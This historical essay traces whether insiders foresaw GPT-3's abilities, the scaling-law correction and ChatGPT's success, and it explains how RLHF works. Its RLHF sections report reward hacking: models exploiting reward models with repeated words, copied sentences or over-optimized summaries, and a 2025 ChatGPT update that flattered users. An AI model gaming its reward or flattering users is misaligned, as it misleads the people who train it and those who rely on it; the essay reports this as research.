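Jack Clark, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and helped him found Anthropic, told Big Technology that the strangest thing was "how inevitable so much of it felt to people on the inside". He was talking about early 2021, when GPT-3 already existed. Even if he remembers that year accurately, his account may not apply to 2019, when Amodei put the odds at even.

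### What GPT-3 could do

Developers at the time usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without fine-tuning. In few-shot tests, they put solved examples (typically 10 to 100) before the question, and the model had to continue the pattern. In zero-shot tests, they gave it only an instruction. They called this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the text it is given, while its parameters stay the same.

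GPT-2 had shown a little in-context learning. It answered 4% of questions correctly on one general-knowledge test. On CoQA, which tests conversation about a passage, it scored 55, more than 35 points below the best fine-tuned systems. Amodei told Patel that a model given a list of house sizes and prices had roughly continued the relationship between them, "not great, but it does it". Insiders had therefore seen signs of in-context learning before GPT-3, but so had readers of the GPT-2 paper.

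Brown and colleagues wrote that since loss improves smoothly with scale, it was "plausible" that in-context learning would also make strong gains, and said they trained GPT-3 to test this hypothesis. The wording is cautious, and they published it along with the results, so it can't prove what they expected beforehand. The gains were strong. GPT-3 scored 81.5 on CoQA with no examples and 85.0 with several. On TriviaQA, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several, and the second score beat fine-tuned systems that also had to answer without looking anything up. It still did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on some reading comprehension tests.

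Arithmetic was the strangest result, because GPT-3 had learned it only from predicting web pages, books and other text. In the few-shot test, the full model got every two-digit addition right and about a quarter of four-digit additions. The smaller models could barely add three-digit numbers.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic used results like this one to argue that nobody can work out beforehand which specific abilities a larger model will have, or at what size they will appear. Eight of them, including Amodei, Kaplan, Brown and Clark, had co-written the GPT-3 paper. The group accepted that loss is predictable. By then researchers had found similar laws for models of images, video and mathematics, as Kaplan and colleagues had conjectured. Ganguli and colleagues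 thought companies were willing to pay for ever larger models because this predictability "de-risks" the investment.

They gave three examples:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three-digit numbers (GPT-3) | Under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, where guessing scores 25% (DeepMind's Gopher) | Under 30% below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
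| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% solved at 68 billion parameters | 13% solved at 138 billion |

Loss can fall smoothly while abilities jump because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Ganguli and colleagues compared it to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a larger model raises the probability it gives the correct token from 20% to 95%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln(0.95 / 0.20), or about 1.56, but its average loss falls by only 0.000016, which is too little to see on a graph of the whole curve. Branwen made a similar argument in a forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, suggesting that the smooth curve is the sum of hundreds or thousands of separate jumps that average out.

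Part of the jump in the arithmetic example may come from the scoring. A three-digit sum counts as right only if every digit is right, so a model that gets each digit right with probability *q* gets the whole answer right with probability about *q*³. Scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to *q* of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, a much less sudden rise. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued in 2023 that many such jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit. The jump also covers a thirteenfold increase in size, because there was no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters.

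The objection weakens the claim that abilities appear abruptly, but it does less to show that anyone could have predicted them. A forecaster would have had to choose to track addition, measure the right quantity in small models, and know how that quantity converts into correct answers. Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that developers may not know an ability exists until somebody asks for it. They gave the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3 that players found they could steer to talk about anything. In their own experiments, they were surprised to find that language models could work as simple recommendation systems with very little training for the purpose.

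These eight researchers had access to more unpublished results on GPT-3 than almost anyone. They also had a commercial interest in seeming to understand their product, so they are probably right when they say they can't predict its abilities. But the paper also supports Anthropic's case for being careful with large models, so emphasizing surprise did not go against their interests.

### Who was surprised

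The GPT-3 paper appeared on 28 May 2020, with no blog post or publicity campaign. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalled that researchers had scoffed at the waste of training so large a model for moderate gains on standard tests. He had followed the subject closely and was still surprised. He had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, and had thought that results from other companies' large models suggested the scaling curves had begun to bend. Instead, he wrote, the benefits of scale had continued "as forecasted by OpenAI". He knew of no one who had predicted, quantitatively, that the new abilities would appear where they did.

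Branwen praised a few people for foreseeing what scale would do, among them Sutskever, Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. He also named the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1998 that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Moravec made that forecast publicly, long before there were any private results to draw on. But Branwen chose the names after GPT-3 had worked, and he didn't count the enthusiasts whose predictions had failed.

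Participants in the workshop on GPT-3 also found it remarkable that such abilities came from simply making the model and its training text bigger. Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. But an outside sceptic predicted in *larger language models may disappoint you* that bigger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That forecast now looks wrong, although the contest-winning systems of 2025 owed much to reinforcement learning as well as size.

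The public became interested in the summer, when OpenAI let some outsiders use the model and they posted examples of what it could write. In July 2020, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much". He called GPT-3 impressive but said that it still had serious weaknesses and made silly mistakes, and that it was only an early glimpse of how AI would change the world. OpenAI was about to start selling access to the model, so he had little to gain from playing it down, though a company may do so to avoid disappointing customers. His assessment of the product was fair. His remark also suggests that he hadn't expected the enthusiasm.

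Amodei sounded more excited. According to Big Technology, he had been restrained about GPT-2, but he told the New York Times that GPT-3 had "this emergent quality". Although he had helped to work out the scaling laws, he singled out the model's ability to recognise a pattern and complete it, which the laws didn't cover.

It is harder to establish what people at Google and DeepMind thought. Branwen, an outsider who relied on their public work, believed that Google's researchers were too focused on products to try anything so expensive, and that DeepMind's researchers expected to build intelligence piece by piece, with a new algorithm for each piece. On 26 October 2020 he noted that no laboratory had come near GPT-3 in the five months since the paper, and took this as a sign that OpenAI's rivals did not believe in scale. His reading of the public record was sound, but DeepMind later disclosed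 that it had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December of that year. It did not announce Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders who judged DeepMind by its publications were wrong about its plans for a year.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural-network pioneer who had taught Sutskever and was working part-time at Google, reacted to GPT-3 with a joke. He wrote that extrapolating its performance suggested that the answer to life, the universe and everything was "just 4.398 trillion parameters". The number is 2 to the power of 42, and 42 is the answer in Douglas Adams's novels. In a 2024 interview, Hinton recalled that Sutskever had always told him that bigger networks would work better. Hinton had thought this a cop-out because new ideas would be needed too, but he now thought Sutskever had been basically right. Since Hinton was admitting a mistake, his account is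 good evidence of what Sutskever believed early on.

### The mistake in the law

OpenAI's researchers also made a mistake that lasted for two years. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with a fixed amount of compute to use most of it on a larger model rather than on more text. They found that when compute grows by a factor *k*, the model should grow by *k*^0.73 and the text by only *k*^0.27.

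This looks odd at first, because the exponent for text in their table (0.095) is larger than the one for parameters (0.076). Their reasoning depended on a third formula, for how the loss changes during training:

*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 + (2,100 / *S*)^0.76

Here *S* is the number of training steps, each of which updates the model's parameters once. The second term shrinks much faster than the first. After 210,000 steps it adds only 0.03 to the loss, so further training seems almost useless and the remaining compute is better used on a bigger model. Kaplan and colleagues therefore recommended stopping well before a model had finished improving. They also said that researchers typically trained smaller models for longer than was efficient.

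In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind team tested the advice by training more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. It found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute should increase both tenfold. The OpenAI rule would increase model size 29-fold and text only 3.5-fold. To check this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and a 530-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on the exam questions where Gopher had scored 60%.

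Developers often sum up the result as a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 had fewer than two. Training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters and 20 tokens for each takes 120*N*² operations. By this rule, GPT-3's compute would have best suited a model of about 51 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. GPT-3 was more than three times that size and was trained on less than a third as much text.

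*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a difference in counting that seems to explain at least part of the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into vectors, while the DeepMind team included them. The omission hardly matters for GPT-3, but one of Kaplan and colleagues' smaller models, with two layers and 128 numbers per token, has about 390,000 parameters by their count and nearly 7 million in all. Because the omitted share shrinks as models get larger, their count overstates how fast model size grows, and therefore how fast the best size grows with the computing budget.

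The mistake did not affect whether scaling would work. Dividing the compute better would have produced a lower loss for the same money, so if anything OpenAI's researchers underestimated what they could get from their budget. Their advice still wasted compute, because several laboratories made the same choice, including DeepMind with Gopher. In 2022 the DeepMind team wrote that current large models in general were "significantly undertrained".

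Hestness and colleagues reported in 2017 that the model size needed to fit a training set grows more slowly than the set itself. This suggests using more text per parameter as models grow, whereas Kaplan and colleagues advised using less. The 2017 result is a hint rather than a direct test, because Hestness and colleagues were looking for the smallest network that could memorize its data, which is a somewhat different question from how best to use a given amount of computation.

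## Assistants trained on human feedback, 2017 to 2022

GPT-3 could do many things, but it often failed to do what people asked. When OpenAI's researchers prompted it in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. It had learned to predict text from the web, where one writing exercise tends to follow another.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned such text predictors into assistants. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, the same month as the transformer, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT five years later. In the papers in between, the researchers usually explained what they hoped the method would do, so the papers are good dated evidence of whether they had a mass product in mind.

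### How RLHF works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that OpenAI used on GPT-3. It has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 requests for this.
2. The model writes several answers to each of about 33,000 requests, and a person ranks them from best to worst. A second network, the reward model, learns from the rankings to give any answer a score.
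3. The first model answers another 31,000 requests. The reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to read the answers at this stage.

Researchers ask people to rank a model's answers because people score them inconsistently. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first tried scores out of ten. They found that two good judges often used the scale differently, and that judges' scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

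The reward model treats a ranking as a set of pairs, so a ranking of four answers gives six comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36. If it gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*P* = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%, as does a lead of 174 Elo points.

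Suppose the request is "Why do we have leap years?" Answer A explains in one sentence that the Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun. Answer B is a long paragraph about the Roman calendar that never gives the reason. An untrained reward model happens to score A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, so it predicts that a person will choose A with a probability of 0.31. The person chooses A. The loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the scores move to 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, the probability of A rises to 0.48 and the loss falls to 0.74. In practice a single comparison changes the scores much less, but over tens of thousands of comparisons the network learns what people tend to like.

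The reward model is still only a guess at what people like, and the third step trains the language model to exploit it. Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a model for cheerful writing and got strings such as "easily easily easily!" The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty when the model drifts from the one it started as:

*R* = *r* − *β* ln(*π* / *ρ*)

Here *r* is the reward model's score for an answer, *π* is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *ρ* is the probability that the original model gave it. The number *β* sets how strict the penalty is.

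Suppose a gushing answer scores 1.5 and a plain one scores 1.0. Training has made the gushing answer a thousand times likelier than it was and left the plain one as likely as before. If *β* is 0.1, the penalty on the gushing answer is 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69, which lowers its score to 0.81, below the plain answer's 1.0. If *β* is 0.03, the penalty is only 0.21, and the gushing answer still scores higher, at 1.29. Ziegler and colleagues used both settings in different experiments.

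### Robots, games and summaries

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) began with the problem of training a system on tasks that are hard to score. Nobody knows how to write a formula that scores how well a robot has scrambled an egg, but most people can recognise a good one. AlphaGo's developers did not have this problem, because every game of Go has a winner.

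The team showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The method was less reliable on Atari games. With 5,500 comparisons, it matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but on Q\*bert the program never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill that had no existing score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

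Christiano and colleagues thought this showed that human feedback was cheap enough to use with the best reinforcement learning systems. They estimated that one Atari game cost about \$36 in labour and about \$25 in computing. They called the work a step towards practical uses in complicated real-world tasks, and linked it to the worry that AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. They did not discuss language models, understandably, since GPT-1 was still a year away.

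They had also seen how the method could go wrong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program that played Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on almost forever.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on only 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote vivid or cheerful continuations that people preferred to the original model's at least 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the model was what the team called a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time when summarizing Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles.

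The people doing the comparisons preferred the copied summaries to summaries written by humans 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. The researchers concluded that some judges had been checking for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate, and that this was not the kind of quality they had wanted to teach. The researchers also once reversed the sign of the reward by accident and left the model training overnight. Because the judges had instructions to mark down sexually explicit text, the reversed reward favored it, and by morning the model wrote nothing else, whatever the opening.

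In their conclusion, Ziegler and colleagues gave a capability reason and a safety reason for applying the method to language. On capability, they singled out dialogue, because nobody can define the goal of a conversation without the person taking part in it, and because a long conversation gives a model trained only to imitate more chances to go off course. On safety, they argued that people will need to explain complicated wishes to AI systems, and that they do this in words. This is a clear forecast, more than three years before ChatGPT, that human feedback would help to make chatbots. Nine months before the paper, Sam Altman had told Elon Musk that he hoped for a good dialogue bot in 2019, so people at OpenAI already wanted one.

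A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using larger models and supervising the judges much more closely. They collected 64,832 comparisons. Judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate people's summaries. Part of the gain came from longer summaries, but their 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time after they corrected for length.

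They also tested how far a model could be trained against the reward model before its summaries got worse. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, people rated them worse while the reward model's scores kept rising, until the scores and people's judgments were negatively correlated. The reward model also favored longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

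Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their main motive was the potential benefits, including long-term safety, of training systems to do what their designers actually want. They argued that a bad summary does little harm, but that more powerful systems will make mistakes that are more serious and harder to spot. They listed dialogue first among the tasks that might benefit, followed by translation, question answering, speech synthesis and music.

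Stiennon and colleagues also came closer than most of their peers to foreseeing how the method might affect ordinary people. They warned that someone could use it to make a model more persuasive or to make people dependent on the model, and that systems like this could cost many people their jobs. Some of this now looks perceptive, because in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered its users, and partly blamed training on users' own ratings. But Stiennon and colleagues had deliberate misuse in mind, and they didn't suggest when any of this might happen.

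### A general assistant

In 2021, a group including Dario Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. In December, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described an assistant that would help with any task involving text and be "helpful, honest, and harmless". A person typed a request into a window, saw two replies and chose the better one.

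Askell and colleagues hardly needed to train the model to get a passable assistant. They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in front of the user's message, and the model carried on in the same manner. None of the examples included a refusal, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The team thought this kind of prompting might go further than they had initially expected. They found that it made small models worse at other tasks but had almost no such effect on large ones.

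Anthropic had described most of what made ChatGPT distinctive a year before its release. But the company saw the assistant mainly as a research tool, as the paper's title, "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", suggests. Askell and colleagues argued that because people could use a general assistant in many ways, it could also fail in many ways, and would therefore reveal problems that a narrow system would hide. They said that researchers used to have a good excuse for not studying these problems directly, because no capable general system existed, but that they no longer did.

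OpenAI applied the full method to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few examples to show it what to do. By the preference formula, these are leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 points. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

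The result for the small InstructGPT was more surprising. It had 1.3 billion parameters, but human raters preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was 135 times its size. It was much better at using its knowledge to answer the question, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop-days of compute, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Learning from demonstrations took 4.9. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on training with human feedback was better value than training larger models, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers had.

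Training on human feedback also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard reading and translation tests, although mixing ordinary text prediction into the training reversed much of the decline. When working from a given text, InstructGPT made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But when asked why it was important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the false premise and offered several explanations. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for customers in January 2022.

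In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same method had improved Anthropic's models on almost every standard language test. They collected new comparisons and retrained the models every week. By that spring, two companies had working assistants that people clearly preferred to raw language models.

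### Did the inventors expect a mass product?

People inside the labs expected training on human feedback to work for dialogue, and it did. There is little sign that they expected tens of millions of people to want the resulting assistants.

OpenAI's own data may have misled them. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the requests that people had typed into OpenAI's test page:

| What people asked for | Share of requests |
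|---|---|
| Writing a new text | 45.6% |
| Answers to open questions | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting a text | 6.6% |
| Summaries | 4.2% |

The rest were smaller categories. Anyone at OpenAI who saw these figures could reasonably have thought chat was a minor use. But the requests came from a page built for developers, and for most of the project OpenAI had chosen its users from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. The figures show what this group wanted a model to write, but not how many other people would use one if they could simply talk to it.

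Ouyang and colleagues compared three ways a company could give others access to such a model: publishing it, restricting it to a few organisations, or letting developers use it over the internet under certain rules. They did not discuss a free chatbot for the general public. They foresaw that models that follow instructions better would also be easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation.

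OpenAI's spending is weak evidence of what it expected, because a company that can improve its main product with under 2% of the original computing would do so even if it expected only a modest gain.

### Christiano looks back

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's early work on the method, had left the company by the time InstructGPT came out. On 25 January 2023, eight weeks after the launch of ChatGPT, he defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano 2023), posted on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. He was answering critics who thought the method had done more harm than good by making language models more useful and speeding up the race to build them.

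He still stood behind his reasons for doing the work between 2017 and 2020. Since at least 2015, he had believed that the simplest plausible way to keep AI systems in line with human wishes would involve people judging what the systems do. RLHF is a basic form of that. But he warned against treating any progress on RLHF as progress on safety.

Christiano also argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was baffled, saying that RLHF was about the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter guessed that most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, and that ChatGPT, by raising OpenAI's value and starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra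 \$10 billion of investment.

OpenAI's own results are evidence against Christiano's view of imitation. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a version of GPT-3 trained only on demonstrations. That is a large gap, but people can prefer an answer without being willing to pay more for it. The commenter also overstated the case. OpenAI built ChatGPT on a newer model than the original GPT-3, gave it a chat window and let people use it free, so RLHF can't explain the whole effect. The \$10 billion figure is a guess.

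A better defence, from another comment on the same post, is that someone else would have done the work anyway. The commenter credited ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3, and thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

Anthropic and DeepMind were also using the method in 2022, but this is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks, because people who had worked with Christiano took the method with them. Amodei co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers before he went to Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving, a co-author in 2019, went on to work on DeepMind's assistant. The stronger evidence is that several other groups had already tried human feedback on dialogue, translation and summaries by 2019, as Ziegler and colleagues acknowledged.

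Christiano's post is useful evidence about foresight, whether or not he was right about the harm. He had a reason to play down the method's commercial effect, since he was defending himself against accusations that he had caused it. But if he meant what he wrote, then two months after ChatGPT's launch the person who had done most to invent the technique still thought it mattered little to companies' income.

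### Google's Meena and LaMDA

Google had a fluent chatbot before OpenAI did. Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer, started it as a side project with few staff and recruited colleagues willing to spend a fifth of their working time on it. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, joined him. Google announced the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's researchers compared Meena with older chatbots such as Cleverbot. They also asked people to judge how sensible various chatbots' replies were and how human they seemed. The two ratings were almost perfectly correlated, with a coefficient of determination of 0.99 out of a possible 1. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google says its new chatbot Meena is the best in the world* that Meena had learned from 341 gigabytes of public social media conversation, eight and a half times as much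 text as GPT-2. It also reported that Google had "released" Meena, but Google had published only a paper and sample conversations. Google said it was not offering a public demonstration because of the difficulty of making the chatbot safe and unbiased.

Shazeer expected much more of the chatbot, predicting that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. He made the prediction in a memo called "Meena Eats the World", which many people at Google read, according to a Wall Street Journal article that the blogger paserbyp (2024) reposted. International Business Times' *Google Spends \$2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer* also relays the Journal's account of the memo.

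The memo is not public, and the Journal relied on people who knew what was in it. They were speaking after ChatGPT had made Shazeer look right, so they may have remembered its boldest lines best. But he wrote it while the chatbot was still called Meena, and Google had renamed it LaMDA by May 2021, so the forecast came at least 18 months before ChatGPT. The forecast also fits Shazeer's earlier suggestion that Google replace its search index with one huge transformer.

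His forecast that chatbots would be important has held up better than its details. By late 2026, chatbots had replaced search engines for some uses, but Google's search engine was still operating, and no company had earned close to trillions from a chatbot.

Google continued to hold the chatbot back. *LaMDA* (2022) described a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google's researchers found that larger models conversed better, but that size did less for safety and accuracy. They therefore used a small number of human judgments to train a filter that discarded unsafe replies, and let the model consult a search system, a translator and a calculator. Ouyang and colleagues worked on some of the same problems and also relied on human judgments.

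When De Freitas and Shazeer pressed for a wider release of the chatbot, Google's executives told them at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, according to a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. The two left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. Shazeer's departure is better evidence of his confidence than the memo, because he gave up a senior job at Google to act on it. In 2024, Google paid \$2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back.

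In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had been testing LaMDA, told the Washington Post that he believed it was sentient. Google said the evidence did not support this and later dismissed him. Google's managers could have taken the worldwide coverage as a sign of enormous public interest in talking to such a system, or as a warning of the trouble the system would cause. In August, the company began letting small groups of people try a restricted version of LaMDA in an app.

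### Sparrow and the first Claude

DeepMind described its assistant, Sparrow, in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (September 2022). Sparrow could search Google, use the results to write a reply and show the user the passages it had relied on. DeepMind trained it with human feedback and asked paid participants to try to make it break a set of rules. DeepMind called Sparrow a research model and a proof of concept, which suggests that it was not planning to release it soon.

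Anthropic trained the first version of its assistant, Claude, in the spring of 2022. In March 2023 the company said it had decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems narrowed. It has also said it did not want to speed up the race to build more capable systems.

| Chatbot | Company and date | Who could use it before ChatGPT | Stated reason for holding it back |
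|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google, January 2020 | Google staff | Hard to make safe and unbiased |
| LaMDA | Google, May 2021 | Small groups, from August 2022 | Below the company's standards for safety and fairness |
| Claude | Anthropic, spring 2022 | Staff and paid testers | Safety research came first, and a release might speed up the race |
| Sparrow | DeepMind, September 2022 | Paid participants | A research model and proof of concept |

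None of the companies cited a lack of demand among these reasons, but their decisions don't show whether they foresaw the demand. A company that expects demand may still hold a product back if it expects the harm to outweigh the gain. Google had a great deal to lose, because people trust its search engine to be accurate and a chatbot that invented facts could damage that trust. Its leaders could have refused Shazeer even if they had believed half of his memo. They could also have refused because they thought chatbots were a novelty, and in that case safety would have been an easy reason to give.

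The evidence suggests that people at Google disagreed about the chatbot's potential more than they collectively failed to see it. Shazeer predicted in writing that it would earn a fortune, and he and De Freitas pressed for a wider release. The executives who turned them down had access to the same chatbot. If they had been convinced it could earn trillions, they would probably have assigned more people to fixing its faults than a side project gets.

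Anthropic's explanation is the only one that implies its leaders expected a strong reaction, since a chatbot that nobody noticed could not speed up a race. But they gave it after ChatGPT had caused that reaction, and it reflects well on them. They also say they feared a reaction from other laboratories, which they knew well, so they could have expected rivals to copy Claude without expecting the public to care.

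## The launch of ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

Google, DeepMind and Anthropic kept their assistants away from the general public for most of 2022. OpenAI put ChatGPT on the open web on 30 November. Of the five events, this launch is the clearest test of how well insiders foresaw the public's response, because OpenAI employees had guessed beforehand how many people would use the chatbot. Within a week they could see that nearly all of them had guessed far too low.

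### An old model in a chat window

ChatGPT was based on an existing model, and OpenAI already had a better one. OpenAI's launch post (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with human feedback in much the same way. It started from a model in the GPT-3.5 series, an improved version of GPT-3 that had finished training early in 2022. Developers could already pay to use models from the series in their own software. ChatGPT added training on conversations in which contractors wrote both sides, and a web page where anyone could type a message and get a reply.

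According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), the project grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI tool from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team liked its conversational style and gave GPT-3.5 a similar interface. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI at first wanted a chatbot mainly to improve its language models, since people's replies would show whether an answer was good.

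The chatbot did not win over its early testers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison 2025) that Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved the general chatbot that autumn. They revived it in November, after the specialist versions had failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI tools.

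By then OpenAI had a much stronger model, GPT-4. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said that it had finished training in about August 2022. Some staff wanted to wait and build the chatbot on GPT-4, or at least to release something more polished. They had just watched Meta withdraw Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after it produced false research.

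Others worried about rumours that a competitor would release a chatbot first, and The Atlantic later reported that the competitor was Anthropic. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work, argued for an early release and for a general chatbot instead of a tool for meetings or coding. Altman agreed about the timing. Accounts of who made the final decision differ, though both could be true. Two members of the team told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote, while the New York Times reported that Altman approved the launch about two weeks beforehand.

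Doubts about ChatGPT lasted until the night before its launch. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled in a company podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked the model ten tough questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Sutskever had been one of the firmest believers in scaling, but he said in a 2023 interview that he had thought people might find ChatGPT boring.

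OpenAI's launch post said the company wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. Brockman told Stratechery that he wanted to test the servers under real use before GPT-4 arrived. Neither goal required a large audience, and the release took little extra work because the model already existed. The decision to launch is therefore poor evidence that anyone expected a hit.

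### What the staff expected

OpenAI's leaders described the launch internally as a "low-key research preview". The phrase became a joke inside the company, and staff had it printed on laptop stickers. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise the launch had happened. Hao and Warzel had interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

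The product is good evidence from the time of what the team expected, because they had to decide what to build before they knew the outcome. ChatGPT launched without a way to look up old conversations, although the team thought it would probably want one. OpenAI also ran a contest for useful feedback, with a prize of up to \$500 in credits. A company expecting millions of users would hardly have worried about getting too little feedback, though OpenAI may have wanted more careful reports than ordinary users write. Nick Turley, who ran the product, said in the *Nick Turley* episode of Lenny's Podcast that the team had planned to call it "Chat with GPT-3.5" because nobody expected it to succeed.

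Several people also made forecasts, which reached the public through journalists:

| Forecast | Period | Where it was reported |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman: "No more than one tweet thread with 5k likes" | Not stated | New York Times, December 2023 |
| Betting pool: highest guess 100,000 users | First week | The Atlantic, November 2023 |
| Bets from a few thousand users to tens of thousands | Up to the end of the first weekend | Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, 2025 |
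| Poll on Slack, the office messaging service: mostly 10,000 to 50,000 users, with one suggestion of a million | Not stated | The Verge, December 2024 |

Brockman made his forecast to staff the day before the launch, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), which relayed the New York Times report. The forecast included a number, so anyone could have checked it. He had already acknowledged his doubts publicly. In January 2023 he admitted to Kahn that his view had been "I don't know if this is going to work," and soon afterwards he told Forbes that "None of us were that enamored by it." He had little reason to invent a low opinion of a product that was by then making his company famous.

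Accounts differ on which period the bets covered. Willison (2023) reproduced the passage from The Atlantic, in which one employee described a pool on the first week. Hao, who co-wrote that article, later wrote in her book that the bets were on the first weekend. ChatGPT came out on a Wednesday, so the weekend ended on its fifth day and the week on its seventh. The difference matters little, because the top guess of 100,000 users was about ten times too low over either period. ChatGPT reached a million users on Monday 5 December.

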